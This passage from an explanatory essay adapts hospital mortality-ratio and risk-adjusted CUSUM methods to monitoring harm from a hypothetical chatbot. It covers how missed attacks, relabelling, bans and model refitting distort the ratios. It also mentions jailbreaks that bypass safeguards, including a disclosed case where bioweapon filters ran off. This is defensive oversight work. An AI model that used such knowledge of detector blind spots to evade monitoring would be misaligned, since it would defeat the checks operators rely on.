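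That did not hold at the Princess Royal Hospital in Telford, where the standardised mortality ratio rose from 105 to 130 in a year. Mohammed and Stevens (2013) investigated the rise in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*. The number of deaths was fairly stable, but the expected number had fallen. The hospital was recording fewer diagnoses per patient, which made its patients look healthier, although they were staying longer. The trust that ran the hospital reviewed case notes and reported no significant concerns about care.

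Recording was probably not the only cause. At the trust's other hospital, in Shrewsbury, the ratio rose from 95 to 110 even though the number of recorded diagnoses increased. The Dr Foster Unit recalibrates its model to the national average every year (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011, *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*). Recalibration reduces a hospital's expected deaths when death rates fall nationally, so it may have contributed to both increases.

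Mohammed and Stevens recommend plotting observed and expected deaths separately as a first step. If the ratio of observed to expected deaths rises because the expected number has fallen, an investigator should check the records as well as the quality of care.

### Mid Staffordshire

Mid Staffordshire, one of the four hospitals in the 2009 study, had a ratio of 127 for 2005–06. After that figure appeared in April 2007, the hospital put much of its effort into checking whether poor recording had caused it. In 2008, the national regulator investigated, concentrating on emergency admissions, and found that poor care had led to unnecessary deaths.

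Recording also affected the ratio. Bottle and colleagues report that the average comorbidity score at Mid Staffordshire rose from 2.8 in 2006–07 to 4.7 in 2008–09, probably because of changes in coding. This raised the number of expected deaths, which seems to have driven the first part of the ratio's fall from its peak of 138 in early 2006. The crude death rate rose slightly over the same period, so this early fall probably did not reflect a real improvement.

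The largest emergency interaction in the 2009 study was also at Mid Staffordshire, where being an emergency patient raised the odds of death by 355% more than the model predicted. Mohammed and colleagues attributed the emergency interactions to admission practices, but poor emergency care could also have caused them.

The case shows that bad recording and bad care can occur together, so finding a flaw in the adjustment does not clear the provider. It does not show that a high ratio reliably identifies poor care. Lilford and Pronovost argue that investigators might have found equally serious failings at other hospitals if they had looked as hard. The ratio also cannot show how many patients died because of poor care. They estimate that only about 1 in 20 hospital deaths is preventable, and they criticize the use of the ratio to blame Mid Staffordshire for 400 excess deaths.

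### An attack detector that misses half the attacks

The same errors can affect AI traffic. In the hypothetical chatbot's riskier month, 3% of requests are adversarial and the model has not changed. Suppose that the chatbot's attack detector caught every adversarial request at baseline but now misses half of them, and that the missed ones count as ordinary English requests.

| Recorded stratum | Requests | Expected harms | Observed harms |
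|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, English | 8.15 million | 81.5 | 380 |
| Ordinary, other languages | 1.7 million | 85 | 85 |
| Adversarial | 150,000 | 300 | 300 |
| All requests | 10 million | 466.5 | 765 |

Expected harms fall from 7.65 to 4.67 per 100,000 requests, so the standardized harm ratio is 1.64 even though the model has not changed. A CUSUM with a limit of 6.9 would signal in about three days.

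The standardized ratio is still closer to the truth than the crude rate, which is 2.28 times its baseline value. But if the detector had deteriorated in the same way while the traffic kept its baseline mix, the crude rate would correctly have stayed at 3.35 and the standardized ratio would have risen to 1.42. Adjustment makes the comparison less accurate when recording has changed more than the case mix has.

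A detector that had always missed half the attacks would distort the ratio less. The baseline rate for "ordinary English" would be 2.10 per 100,000, which already includes the missed attacks, and the riskier month's ratio would be 1.38. The ratio would still exceed 1 because missed attacks would make up a larger share of the requests recorded as ordinary that month than in the baseline.

Errors in the other direction can hide a deterioration. Suppose that in the masked month, when every harm rate has doubled, a new version of the detector starts labelling about 1 in 100 ordinary English requests as adversarial. The risk model then assigns each mislabelled request 200 times its correct risk. Expected harms double, and the ratio of observed to expected harms falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

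A change in what the label means can have a similar effect. Suppose an old attack becomes popular on social media, and thousands of curious people copy it. The adversarial share rises from 1% to 3%, as in the riskier month, but the copied attacks succeed only 20 times per 100,000. The detector labels them all correctly, so the risk model predicts 7.65 harms per 100,000 requests, but an unchanged chatbot would produce only 4.05. The ratio of actual to predicted harms is then 0.53. If the chatbot became twice as dangerous for every kind of request, the ratio would rise to only 1.06.

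### Three causes of the same numbers

An operator can run the hospital test on AI traffic, with periods in place of hospitals. The test can reveal a recording error before the overall ratio moves much. If the detector missed only 10% of the attacks in the riskier month, the overall ratio would be 1.08, but the requests recorded as ordinary English would lead to 140 harms instead of the expected 80.

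The test can't identify the cause. When the detector misses half the attacks, the harm rate for requests recorded as ordinary English is 4.7 times the baseline rate. At least three different events could produce exactly those counts:

- **Recording:** the detector is missing attacks.
- **Meaning:** the requests really are ordinary English ones, but of a riskier kind than before, such as more questions about medicines.
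- **Performance:** the chatbot has got worse at answering the same ordinary requests.

In the first two cases, the operator should correct the risk model. In the third, correcting it would remove the evidence that the chatbot had got worse.

Statistics alone can't separate these causes. A recorded stratum may contain several kinds of request, so its harm rate, like the crude rate, is a weighted average. Recording errors and changes in meaning alter the weights, while a change in performance alters the rates being averaged. Because the data contain only the label, the period and the outcome, investigators can calculate the average from them but not the weights or rates behind it. More data of the same sort would only make the estimate of the average more precise. Mohammed and colleagues conclude that investigators have to do "detective work" instead.

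An AI operator can do part of this work by replaying requests recorded as ordinary English through the baseline model. If the chatbot has got worse but those requests are of the same kind as before, the baseline model should produce about 10 harms per million requests. If the problem is recording or meaning, it should produce about 47. To tell a recording problem from a problem of meaning, people can read the requests behind the 380 harm events. If the detector is at fault, about 300 of those requests will be attacks. The reviewers, like an automated labeller, should see only the request.

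### Which AI risk factors are most exposed

For an AI service, applying the rule of thumb means asking whether the same request would get the same label in another month or under another version of the product. The table applies this test to some likely risk factors. The ratings are judgements based on how operators record each factor, not measurements.

| Risk factor | What could change | Exposure |
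|---|---|---|
| Adversarial or not | Attackers learn to evade the detector, or the operator updates it | High |
| Topic or purpose | The operator changes the model or instructions that assign the label | High |
| Age of the account and its earlier requests | Banned users return with new accounts, making new accounts riskier | Medium |
| Tools the user asked for | The product turns a tool on by default, so its use says less about the user | Medium |
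| Language of the request | Attackers start translating their requests | Lower |

Errors in the adversarial label are the most dangerous, because the label changes a request's expected risk by a factor of 200 and attackers have a reason to avoid it. Confusing English with another language changes expected risk by only a factor of five.

*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* points out that a patient's earlier admissions may not mean the same thing at every hospital. Account history has a similar problem, because a company's logs can record an account's age accurately without showing whether its owner is new.

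Relabelling the stored baseline and refitting the risk model works for a new attack detector as it does for a new harm classifier. It does not help with attacks that both the old and new detectors miss, so people also need to check random samples of requests that the detector labels ordinary. Attacks made up 1 in 100 requests at baseline and harm events about 1 in 30,000, so a sample of a few thousand requests can show that a detector misses half the attacks, even though the sample would probably contain no harm events.

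## Should a rise in adversarial requests be adjusted away?

Missed attacks distort the expected harms by mistake. But even if the operator labels every attack correctly, someone has to decide whether a rise in attacks should raise the expected harms at all. In the riskier month, the hypothetical chatbot's harm events rose from 335 to 765 while its standardized harm ratio stayed at 1.0. The count measures *burden*, the amount of harm that reaches the world. The ratio measures *performance*, how well the system handles a given request. The definition of the ratio links the two:

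harm events = expected harms × standardized harm ratio

This gives 765 × 1.0 in the riskier month and about 180 × 2.0 in the masked month, when performance was twice as bad but the burden hardly rose.

Harm events are only a rough measure of burden, because a harmful answer that any search engine would have supplied counts the same as one that speeds up a serious cyberattack. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic tries to estimate *uplift*, or how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. A count of harm events under a fixed policy does not measure uplift.

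### The case for adjusting

The argument for adjusting has three premises: attackers choose to attack, the chatbot's developers have not changed the system, and a fair measure of a system should change only when the system does. If all three hold, 1.0 is the right result for the riskier month, and the developers should not be held responsible for other people's decisions.

Attackers choose whether to target a system, but that choice depends on what the system offers. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the hacking abilities of its model Mythos 5 make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". If a more capable model draws more attackers, the decision to release it is one cause of the rise in adversarial requests.

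Whether the developer has changed the system depends on what counts as the system. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners have access to it. If Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to everyone, the model would be unchanged, but harm would probably rise. Adjusting the ratio for the share of adversarial requests would attribute much of that rise to case mix.

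Safeguards can also disappear without any change to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people were giving feedback on Anthropic's models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could count the dangerous requests without going back to the raw transcripts.

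Adjusting away a rise in adversarial requests is fair for some decisions but not others. An operator deciding whether to roll back a model needs a harm rate adjusted for changes in traffic, but that adjustment is wrong for deciding whether the service is safe enough to keep open, because its safety depends on the traffic it actually receives.

### The case against adjusting

A harmful answer does the same damage whether the request was easy or hard to handle, which is a good reason to publish the burden. The operator still needs the ratio to decide whether to look for a fault in the model.

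A more serious objection is that the share of adversarial requests depends partly on the system itself. Attackers target systems where attacks work and tell each other what succeeded. Anthropic's draft severity scale for *jailbreaks* (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards) gives a higher score to a public technique than to one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, even if both unlock the same abilities. A flaw can therefore become more dangerous as knowledge of it spreads, without any change to the model.

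Developers also treat access control as part of their defences. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists filters, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. If a developer's safety case relies on keeping attackers out, testing it requires a measure that counts how many get in.

### When adjustment removes the effect

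A causal diagram shows where the two sides disagree. Here "the service" means the model together with its filters, access rules and account bans.

```
outside events --A--> adversarial share --C--> harm events
                              ^                     ^
                              |                     |
                              B                     D
                              |                     |
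                              +---- the service ----+
```

Arrow D is the service's handling of a given request. Adjusting for the adversarial share removes every effect that passes along arrow C. If only outside events change the share, there is no arrow B, so adjustment removes a bias and leaves the effect along D. If the service also affects the share, adjustment removes the part of the service's effect that runs through B and C.

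A hospital's risk model should leave out whatever the hospital itself does. The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, convened an expert panel whose report, *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors* (2014), gives the example of hand washing, which helps prevent infections. Account bans prevent harm in much the same way.

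The table shows how three events would affect the hypothetical chatbot.

| Event | Adversarial requests a month | Harm events | Standardized harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 335 | 1.0 |
| Published exploit | 300,000 | 765 | 1.0 |
| Account bans | 50,000 | 235 | 1.0 |
| Launch in a new market | 140,000 | 513 | 1.0 |

The published exploit is one possible explanation for the riskier month. Suppose someone publicises a trick that already worked at baseline, and many more people start using it. If the trick works on every company's chatbot, the rise is mostly an outside event. If it works only on this one, the 400 extra harm events from adversarial requests result from a flaw the model already had at baseline, so the ratio stays at 1.0.

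In the second event, the operator bans the accounts that send half of the adversarial requests. This prevents 100 harm events a month, but the adjusted ratio does not fall. The ratio also would not rise if the operator later dismissed the team responsible for the bans and the attackers returned. For a claim about the whole service, adjustment removes the effect that the operator wants to measure.

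The launch adds 2 million requests a month, of which 98% are ordinary requests in languages other than English and 2% are adversarial. The launch did not make anyone become an attacker, so it is right to adjust for the change in requests when judging the model. But the service now causes 178 more harm events a month, and whoever approves the launch should consider them. If some of the new attackers would otherwise have used a rival's chatbot, total harm rises by fewer than 178 events a month.

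The cause of a rise in adversarial requests is rarely obvious. The operator can check whether the rise began when an exploit appeared, whether the new requests use that exploit, and whether other services saw the same rise. Releasing a new model version gradually gives better evidence. If the operator randomly assigns existing accounts to the old or new version, and those with the new version send more attacks on average, then the new version is encouraging attacks. This test would miss attackers who open accounts because they heard about the new version, since they could be assigned to either version.

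### Hospitals with poor patients

US health policy has had a similar dispute over whether to adjust hospitals' results for patients' poverty. Poor patients tend to have worse outcomes, partly for reasons outside a hospital's control. The National Quality Forum used to oppose the adjustment because it might hide worse care for the poor. Its 2014 panel recommended allowing adjustment where there was both a plausible reason to think poverty affected the outcome and evidence that it did. The panel also wanted every adjusted measure to come with instructions for reporting results separately for each social group.

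Opponents feared that adjustment would treat bad care for poor patients as normal and weaken hospitals' motivation to improve it. The panel found no evidence for or against an effect on motivation. It replied that "expected" deaths are a statistical average, not a judgement about what is acceptable. Likewise, expecting 765 harms in the riskier month does not mean that 765 harms are acceptable.

Most of the panel worried more about the effects of not adjusting. Without adjustment, financial penalties could take money from hospitals that serve the poor and give other hospitals a reason to avoid poor patients. The panel cited a study which found that, in the first year of Medicare's readmission penalties, hospitals serving many poor patients were more than twice as likely as others to receive high penalties.

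The panel's general rule is to adjust for factors that would stay the same if the patient went to another hospital. A patient's income meets this rule, and so does the adversarial label, because an attack is still an attack when someone sends it to another company. But the rule applies to each case separately and doesn't account for why the cases arrived. The argument for adjusting is weaker for adversarial requests because a developer can change how many attackers use its service, whereas a hospital, as the panel points out, cannot change a patient's income or education.

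A hospital's expected deaths also come from the experience of many hospitals, so one that treats its poor patients unusually badly will still have more deaths than expected. The chatbot's expected harms come only from its own past. If its defences were weak at baseline, the adjustment counts the harms caused by that weakness as expected.

A hospital under pressure to improve an unadjusted figure might turn away poor patients, which would hurt them. A chatbot's operator under the same pressure might turn away attackers, which is usually desirable, but it might also turn away people who only look like attackers. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

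The panel's recommendation led to a trial rather than a general change. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Adjusting for social risk factors in performance measures feasible*, the Forum considered 303 measures between 2015 and 2017, found a conceptual basis for adjusting 65, and endorsed 17 of those.

Medicare uses a different method for its readmission penalties, which cut a hospital's payments by up to 3% if too many patients return within 30 days. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explains that since the 2019 fiscal year the law has required Medicare to compare each hospital with others that have a similar share of poor patients. Medicare sorts hospitals into five peer groups by the share of stays by patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. A hospital's readmission ratio counts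 as excessive if it is above the median for its group, instead of above 1.

*Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method* (McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues, 2019) applied the old and new penalty rules to the same 3,173 hospitals, using four medical conditions. Peer groups reduced the share of hospitals facing a penalty from 79% to 75%. In the group with the most poor patients, it fell from 92% to 78%. The law keeps total payments the same, so lower penalties for some hospitals mean higher ones for others. These figures show which hospitals pay under each rule, but not how many readmissions the hospitals could have prevented.

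The US health department's planning office (ASPE) later opposed both kinds of allowance. Its 2020 report to Congress, *Social Risk Factors and Performance in Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Program*, recommends against adjusting outcomes such as readmissions for poverty, because hospitals have some control over these outcomes, for example through follow-up care. The office proposes reporting results separately for poor patients and giving money and advice to the hospitals that treat them. Once that support existed, Medicare would drop the peer groups, which hold hospitals to different standards.

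Peer groups based on the adversarial share would work badly for AI services, because a service that stopped banning attackers could move into a group with a more lenient standard. Giving extra help to every service under heavy attack avoids this problem, as long as the harm limit stays the same.

### Monitoring a risk that people act on

Bans cause another problem, because they change which attackers remain. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study a medical version in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. One of their examples is software that warns doctors when a patient is likely to develop septic shock. Doctors give antibiotics to the patients it rates as high-risk, and many of those patients stay well, which makes the warnings look mistaken. The analyst can limit monitoring to patients who received no extra treatment, but most of them had a low predicted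 risk to begin with.

Feng and colleagues prove that monitoring untreated patients can still work if the analyst compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds:

- Doctors' decisions depend only on the predicted risk and other recorded facts that the analyst also takes into account.
- Doctors also use unrecorded information, but at each level of predicted risk, the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time.

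Even then, detection can be slow. If doctors trust the software enough to treat almost everyone it rates as high-risk, there are few untreated patients left to check those ratings against.

A change in ban policy can break both conditions. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's adversarial requests come from amateurs, who succeed 50 times per 100,000 requests, and 20% come from skilled attackers, who succeed 800 times per 100,000. The average is still 200. A new ban rule removes three-quarters of the amateurs' requests but none of the skilled attackers', so harm events fall from 335 to 305. The risk model still assigns every adversarial request the average risk, so expected harms fall further, to 215. The ban made the service safer, but the ratio of observed to expected harms rises to 1.42, as if the chatbot had got worse.

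Replaying the remaining adversarial requests through the baseline model would show that it fails just as often. Unlike doctors, the operator can also send the requests that a filter blocks to the model and withhold the answers, which shows how the model would have handled the traffic without the filter.

### How common are attackers?

Public data on attackers mostly cover accounts, not requests. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million bans it had reported in January for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

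Attacks did not necessarily rise eightfold, because the bans cover any breach of the company's terms, including use from countries where it does not offer its service. One person can also open many accounts, and a better detector produces more bans from the same number of attackers. The page gives neither the total number of accounts nor the number of requests from banned accounts, so readers cannot calculate an adversarial share from it.

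In the first half of 2026, the company received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans equal about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the rate of mistaken bans, because many people who lose an account never appeal.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of attacker also changes. *What Anthropic's Red Team Found Analyzing 832 Malicious AI Accounts* summarises the company's study of accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The study includes only accounts Anthropic caught, so a change in detection could explain part of the rise. If the hypothetical chatbot's attackers changed in a similar way, a single baseline risk for all adversarial requests would soon be out of date.

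The crude harm rate depends heavily on the share of requests that are adversarial. An operator therefore has to measure that share in its own traffic by having people read random samples of requests, and cannot infer it from published ban counts.

### Two charts

The operator can track both burden and performance by plotting unadjusted harm events on one chart and running a risk-adjusted CUSUM on another. Leaving the adversarial label out of the risk model would be a poor compromise, because the resulting ratio would mix the two quantities, as it did when the chatbot's operator adjusted only for language.

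The burden chart's limit should come from the safety case, not the baseline. A limit of 5 harm events per 100,000 requests allows the chatbot about 117 a week. In the riskier month it would cause about 179 a week, far more than chance could explain. The operator should then tighten access or strengthen the filters, even though the model is no worse. A signal on the performance chart is a reason to check the labels and replay requests, and to consider a rollback if the model is at fault.

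The burden chart should show the total number of harm events as well as the rate, because the total can grow while the rate stays within its limit. After the launch in the new market, the crude rate is 4.28 per 100,000, within the limit, but harm events have risen by 53%.

The two charts test different claims in a safety case:

| Claim | Burden chart | Performance chart |
|---|---|---|
| The service causes fewer than 5 harm events per 100,000 requests | Can support or overturn it for current traffic | Cannot test it |
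| The model handles requests as safely as it did at baseline | Cannot test it | Can support or overturn it, if the labels and risk model are sound |
| Access rules and bans keep attacks rare | Can cast doubt on it | Cannot test it |
| The service would stay within the limit if attacks tripled | Cannot test it before they do | Can overturn the assumption that the stratum rates are still at baseline |

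To test the claim about bans, the operator also needs to plot the adversarial share. A low share supports the claim only if the detector is reliable and the share rises when the bans are relaxed, since attackers may simply have lost interest. To test the claim about tripled attacks, the operator can apply the current stratum rates to an assumed mix of requests. At the riskier month's mix, even the baseline model would cause 7.65 harm events per 100,000, so the claim was already false before attacks increased.

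## Errors and ageing in the risk model

A performance chart compares harm events with the risk model's predictions, so it is only as accurate as those predictions. They can be wrong from the start, because the operator had too few harm events to fit the model, or become wrong as attacks, users and products change.

### How wrong predictions become wrong alarms

Suppose a request's true risk is q and the model predicts p. On a chart built to detect a doubling of rare harms, each harm event adds 0.693 to the score and each request subtracts about p. The average change per request is therefore

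average change = 0.693q − p

If the predicted risk p equals the true risk q, the score drifts down. If p is less than 0.693q, the score climbs until it reaches the limit, even if nothing has changed. This threshold is equivalent to a standardized harm ratio of 1/0.693 = 1.44. The chart responds in the same way whether harms have risen or the predictions were too low.

A chart designed to detect an R-fold rise in rare harms starts to climb when the risk model's predictions fall below a threshold of (log R)/(R − 1) times the true risk. This threshold is 87% for a chart designed to detect a 30% rise and 94% for a 13% rise, so a more sensitive chart needs a more accurate risk model. The threshold is also higher when harm is common. By Steiner and colleagues' formula, a chart designed to detect doubled odds of death starts to climb when predictions fall below 72% of the true risk for patients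 with a 10% risk of death, and below 83% for those with a 50% risk.

False alarms become frequent well before predictions fall that far. The table shows the rare-event calculation for the hypothetical chatbot at its baseline mix, with a control limit of 6.9.

| Predicted risk as a share of true risk | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 10 days | 21 hours |
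| 80% | 1 month | 24 hours |
| 90% | 3 months | 28 hours |
| 100% | 1 year | 34 hours |
| 110% | 3.5 years | 43 hours |
| 120% | 11 years | 57 hours |
| 150% | 240 years | 8 days |

Overprediction by 10% makes false alarms much rarer and delays the detection of a doubling in the harm rate by only nine hours. But it delays the detection of smaller increases much more, raising the average time to detect a 30% rise from 16 days to 39. If the model predicts twice the true risk, a doubling of the harm rate makes the observed harms match the predictions, so the chart signals only by chance, after about six months.

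Overprediction is easier to miss than underprediction because it doesn't set off alarms that lead someone to check the model. This is a good reason to run the second chart that Steiner and colleagues suggest, which tests for a halving of the odds. For rare harms, its score climbs steadily once predicted risk exceeds about 139% of true risk. Beyond that same point, the first chart no longer climbs steadily after the odds double, so the second chart gives a warning when the first has become unreliable.

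### Too few harms to fit the model

If the chatbot's operator fits the risk model to one month's 335 harm events, chance alone makes the model's overall predicted harm rate uncertain by about 11% either way. A chart meant to give one false alarm a year might then give one as often as every three months or as rarely as every four years. With a full year of data, that range would narrow to between 8 and 18 months.

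A small simulation in the original surgical paper showed that its chart was sensitive to errors in the estimated patient mix and risk model. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, studied the problem more systematically with the same 6,994 heart operations. They treated the full dataset as the truth, drew random samples from it, and used each sample to choose a control limit meant to give an average of one false alarm per 1,000 patients. When the samples had about 50 deaths each, the true average ranged from 564 to 1,420 patients per false alarm, with a standard deviation of 132. With 250 deaths per sample, the standard deviation fell to 57.

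Those figures probably understate the problem. Jones and Steiner seem to have let sampling error affect the control limit but not the patients' scores, which they calculated from the true risks. Their limits ran from 2.25 to 3.01, and the rare-event calculation suggests that this variation alone could produce the whole range. In practice, the scores would come from the same imperfect model. A model fitted to data with 50 deaths could easily predict risks 14% too low, which would shorten the time between false alarms by roughly another third.

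Jones and Steiner found that most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate. The error remained large even when they gave every patient the same risk, which left no risk factors to estimate. An operator with few harm events should therefore worry more about the overall harm rate in the risk model than about the exact weight of each risk factor.

Waiting for more data is often impractical. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) reports that CUSUMs need impractically large amounts of baseline data to bring this variation down far enough. The alternative is to raise the control limit to allow for the uncertainty. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, work out how far to raise it by using the *bootstrap*, which imitates sampling error by drawing new datasets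 at random from the original one:

1. Fit the risk model to the baseline data and find the limit that would give the desired false-alarm rate if the model were exactly right.
2. Draw cases at random from the baseline data, allowing repeats, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Refit the model to it.
3. Treat the original model as the truth, and calculate how far the limit chosen with the refitted model is from the limit that model would really need.
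4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and raise the original limit by enough to cover the shortfall in, for example, 90% of the repetitions.

They tested the correction on a related chart that tracks how long people survive. They wanted the probability of a false alarm during the monitoring period to be at most 10%. The correction raised the share of simulated charts that met this target from only about 60% to about 90%.

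In their simpler simulations, the correction only slightly delayed detection of real changes, and the hypothetical chatbot's operator could expect a similar result. Raising the limit from 6.9 to about 8 would give 90% confidence that false alarms come no more than once a year on average, allowing for the uncertainty in the 335 baseline harms. Detecting a doubling would take about six hours longer.

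### A model of the wrong form

More data reduces chance errors, but not errors from choosing the wrong kind of model. Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner (2025), in *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, simulated a cancer registry with about 3,750 new patients a year, in which the extra risk of death from cancer changed in steps over the years after diagnosis. They set each chart's limit to give a 5% probability of a false alarm over five years. The average false-alarm probability was 5.7% when the fitted model also used steps and 10.2% when it used a smooth curve.

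The surgical risk model has a similar weakness. It assumes that each extra point on the Parsonnet score raises the log odds of death by the same amount. If the true relationship is curved, the model will predict too many deaths at some scores and too few at others. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* (2019) tested the effect of a curved relationship and found that the false alarm rate changed very little for some patient mixes and as much as doubled for others. A surgeon will get more false alarms if the model underpredicts deaths for most of their patients than if its errors balance out across them.

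The calculation of the control limit can also be inaccurate. Wittenberg recalculated the average run length of the original surgical chart with much finer steps and got about 7,400 operations instead of 9,600. The centre would therefore have had a false alarm about every seven years rather than every nine.

### Why false alarms depend on the case mix

A chart's false-alarm rate depends on the case mix even when the risk model is perfect. If performance is unchanged, risk adjustment makes the score drift down on average for any mix of patients, but how much the score varies still depends on the mix. High-risk patients die more often, so a mix with more of them makes the score move more and reach the limit sooner by chance.

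Wittenberg set a chart to give an average of one false alarm per 7,500 operations at the surgical centre's original patient mix. With the same limit, the surgeon with the riskiest patients would have one per 6,063 operations and the surgeon with the safest patients one per 10,759. The centre's mix varied much less from year to year than it did between surgeons, and its average stayed between 6,713 and 7,974 operations per false alarm. A shared limit was a bigger problem for comparing surgeons than for following the centre over time.

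Tian and colleagues had found, from a few patient mixes, that false alarms became more common as average risk rose. Wittenberg confirmed this with a much larger set of simulations and found that the average risk score mattered far more than the shape of its distribution. The mix also affects how quickly a chart detects real changes. When Wittenberg gave each mix its own limit, so that all had the same false-alarm rate, detecting a doubling of the odds took 142 operations with an artificial high-risk mix and 296 with an artificial low-risk one.

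False alarms are more frequent in riskier months, even when harms are as rare as the chatbot's. An operator who wants the same number of false alarms every month needs a limit that changes with the traffic.

One solution is to reset the limit by simulation, as *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* does after every patient. For a chatbot, once a day would probably be enough. Each day, the operator uses the predicted risks of that day's requests to simulate harm events on thousands of copies of the chart, assuming that performance has not changed. The operator then sets the day's limit so that 1 in 365 of the copies exceeds it, discards those copies, and continues with the rest the next day. If the risk model is right, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 365 each day however the mix changes, and the operator does not have to predict future traffic.

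The simulated harm events come from the risk model, so these limits do not correct its errors. If the model predicts 20% too few harms, the simulated charts and the limits will both be too low.

### Limits that follow the noise

A limit can also adapt to how variable recent results have been, but this is riskier. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested such a rule on a synthetic benchmark for monitoring medical AI. They generated three artificial patient cohorts for each of 16 diseases and ran a CUSUM on the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with public insurance or none. In each of the 48 runs, they set the limit at a multiple of the gap's standard deviation over a period without change, and later introduced a real shift.

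With the limit at six standard deviations, the chart detected 40 of the 48 shifts. Seven of the eight misses came from one cohort, and all 27 false alarms came from another. The cohort with seven misses had the noisiest data, so its shifts were already the hardest to see. The rule also made the chart least sensitive there, because it sets a higher limit when the data are noisier. The limit averaged 0.33 in that cohort, compared with 0.29 in the cohort with one miss.

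However, the noise itself probably hid the shifts more than the higher limit did. When Roy and colleagues lowered the limit to four standard deviations, the chart still missed seven of these shifts. That limit would be about 0.22 in the noisiest cohort, well below the limit that worked in the other cohort. Three artificial cohorts are too few to show how often this would happen in real data. But a limit tuned on one group may not work on another, so an operator should test each limit on the traffic it will monitor.

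A chatbot's operator could have the same problem after a month with several bursts of attacks. The bursts would make daily harm counts vary more, so a limit based on that variation would rise just when attackers were most active. Limits based on the predicted risks of incoming requests avoid this because they do not depend on how many harms the chatbot caused.

### How risk models age

A risk model that was accurate when the operator fitted it can become inaccurate. The standard example is EuroSCORE, a widely used European risk score for heart surgery. It was based on operations in the 1990s and came to predict too many deaths as care improved. A surgeon whose results had fallen behind those of other surgeons could still appear better than expected. The score's developers eventually replaced it with EuroSCORE II, based on more recent patients.

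Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, review similar problems in newer models. Five machine-learning models for predicting the risks of heart surgery became less accurate on British data from 2012 to 2019. In another study, seven models of acute kidney injury stayed about as good at ranking patients over nine years, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. An operator who checks only whether a risk model ranks requests correctly would therefore miss drift in its predicted probabilities, which matters most for expected harms.

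AI risk models are likely to age faster than surgical ones, partly because attackers find better techniques. At the chatbot's baseline mix, adversarial requests cause 200 of the 335 harm events. If those requests became 74% more successful against an unchanged model, total predicted risk would fall to 69% of true risk and the chart would soon signal. In the riskier month, when adversarial requests are three times as common, a 56% increase in their success rate would be enough.

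New uses can also change the risk within a stratum, for example if ordinary English requests include more questions about medicines. If a new tool lets the chatbot send emails and its baseline version couldn't, there is no meaningful baseline risk of a harmful email. The operator needs to choose a new baseline for those requests and monitor them separately.

When releases are frequent, teams may be tempted to reset the baseline each time, which can hide a gradual rise in harm. Suppose each new version of the chatbot has a harm rate 5% higher than the last. Comparing each version with the previous one gives a ratio of 1.05 every time, which a chart built to detect a doubling will almost never pick up. After eight releases, the harm rate is 48% higher than it was at the start.

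### Refitting can hide a slow deterioration

Refitting an ageing model on recent data, the obvious remedy, can hide a decline in the system's performance, because those data include the harms that the current system has caused. If the system is getting worse, the refitted model will predict more harm, and the worse performance will look normal.

A 1998 method for monitoring heart surgery, *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, adjusted each patient's predicted risk for the hospital's recent performance. Steiner and colleagues accept that this updating helps if the first estimate was poor, but warn that it may leave small, gradual changes undetected.

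Each cell in the table gives one month's ratio of observed to expected harms, assuming the chatbot's harm rate for every kind of request rises by 3% a month.

| Risk model | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the original baseline | 1.19 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| Refitted monthly on the previous 12 months | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Refitted monthly on the previous month | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

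The score starts to climb steadily after about a year with the fixed model but never does with either refitted model, even though the chatbot becomes twice as dangerous in two years.

The fixed model has the opposite weakness. If the chatbot stays the same but better attacks and riskier uses raise the risk of its requests by 3% a month, the first row of the table will not change. The fixed model's chart will eventually signal that the chatbot has got worse when it has not, and the two refitted models will be more accurate.

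Jones and Steiner suggest starting to monitor early and continuing to update the model, using only data from periods when performance was normal. This would keep a sudden failure out of the new baseline if someone noticed it. It gives little protection against a slow deterioration, because the operator relies on the chart to identify abnormal periods and the chart has not signalled.

### Keeping the old model and the old system

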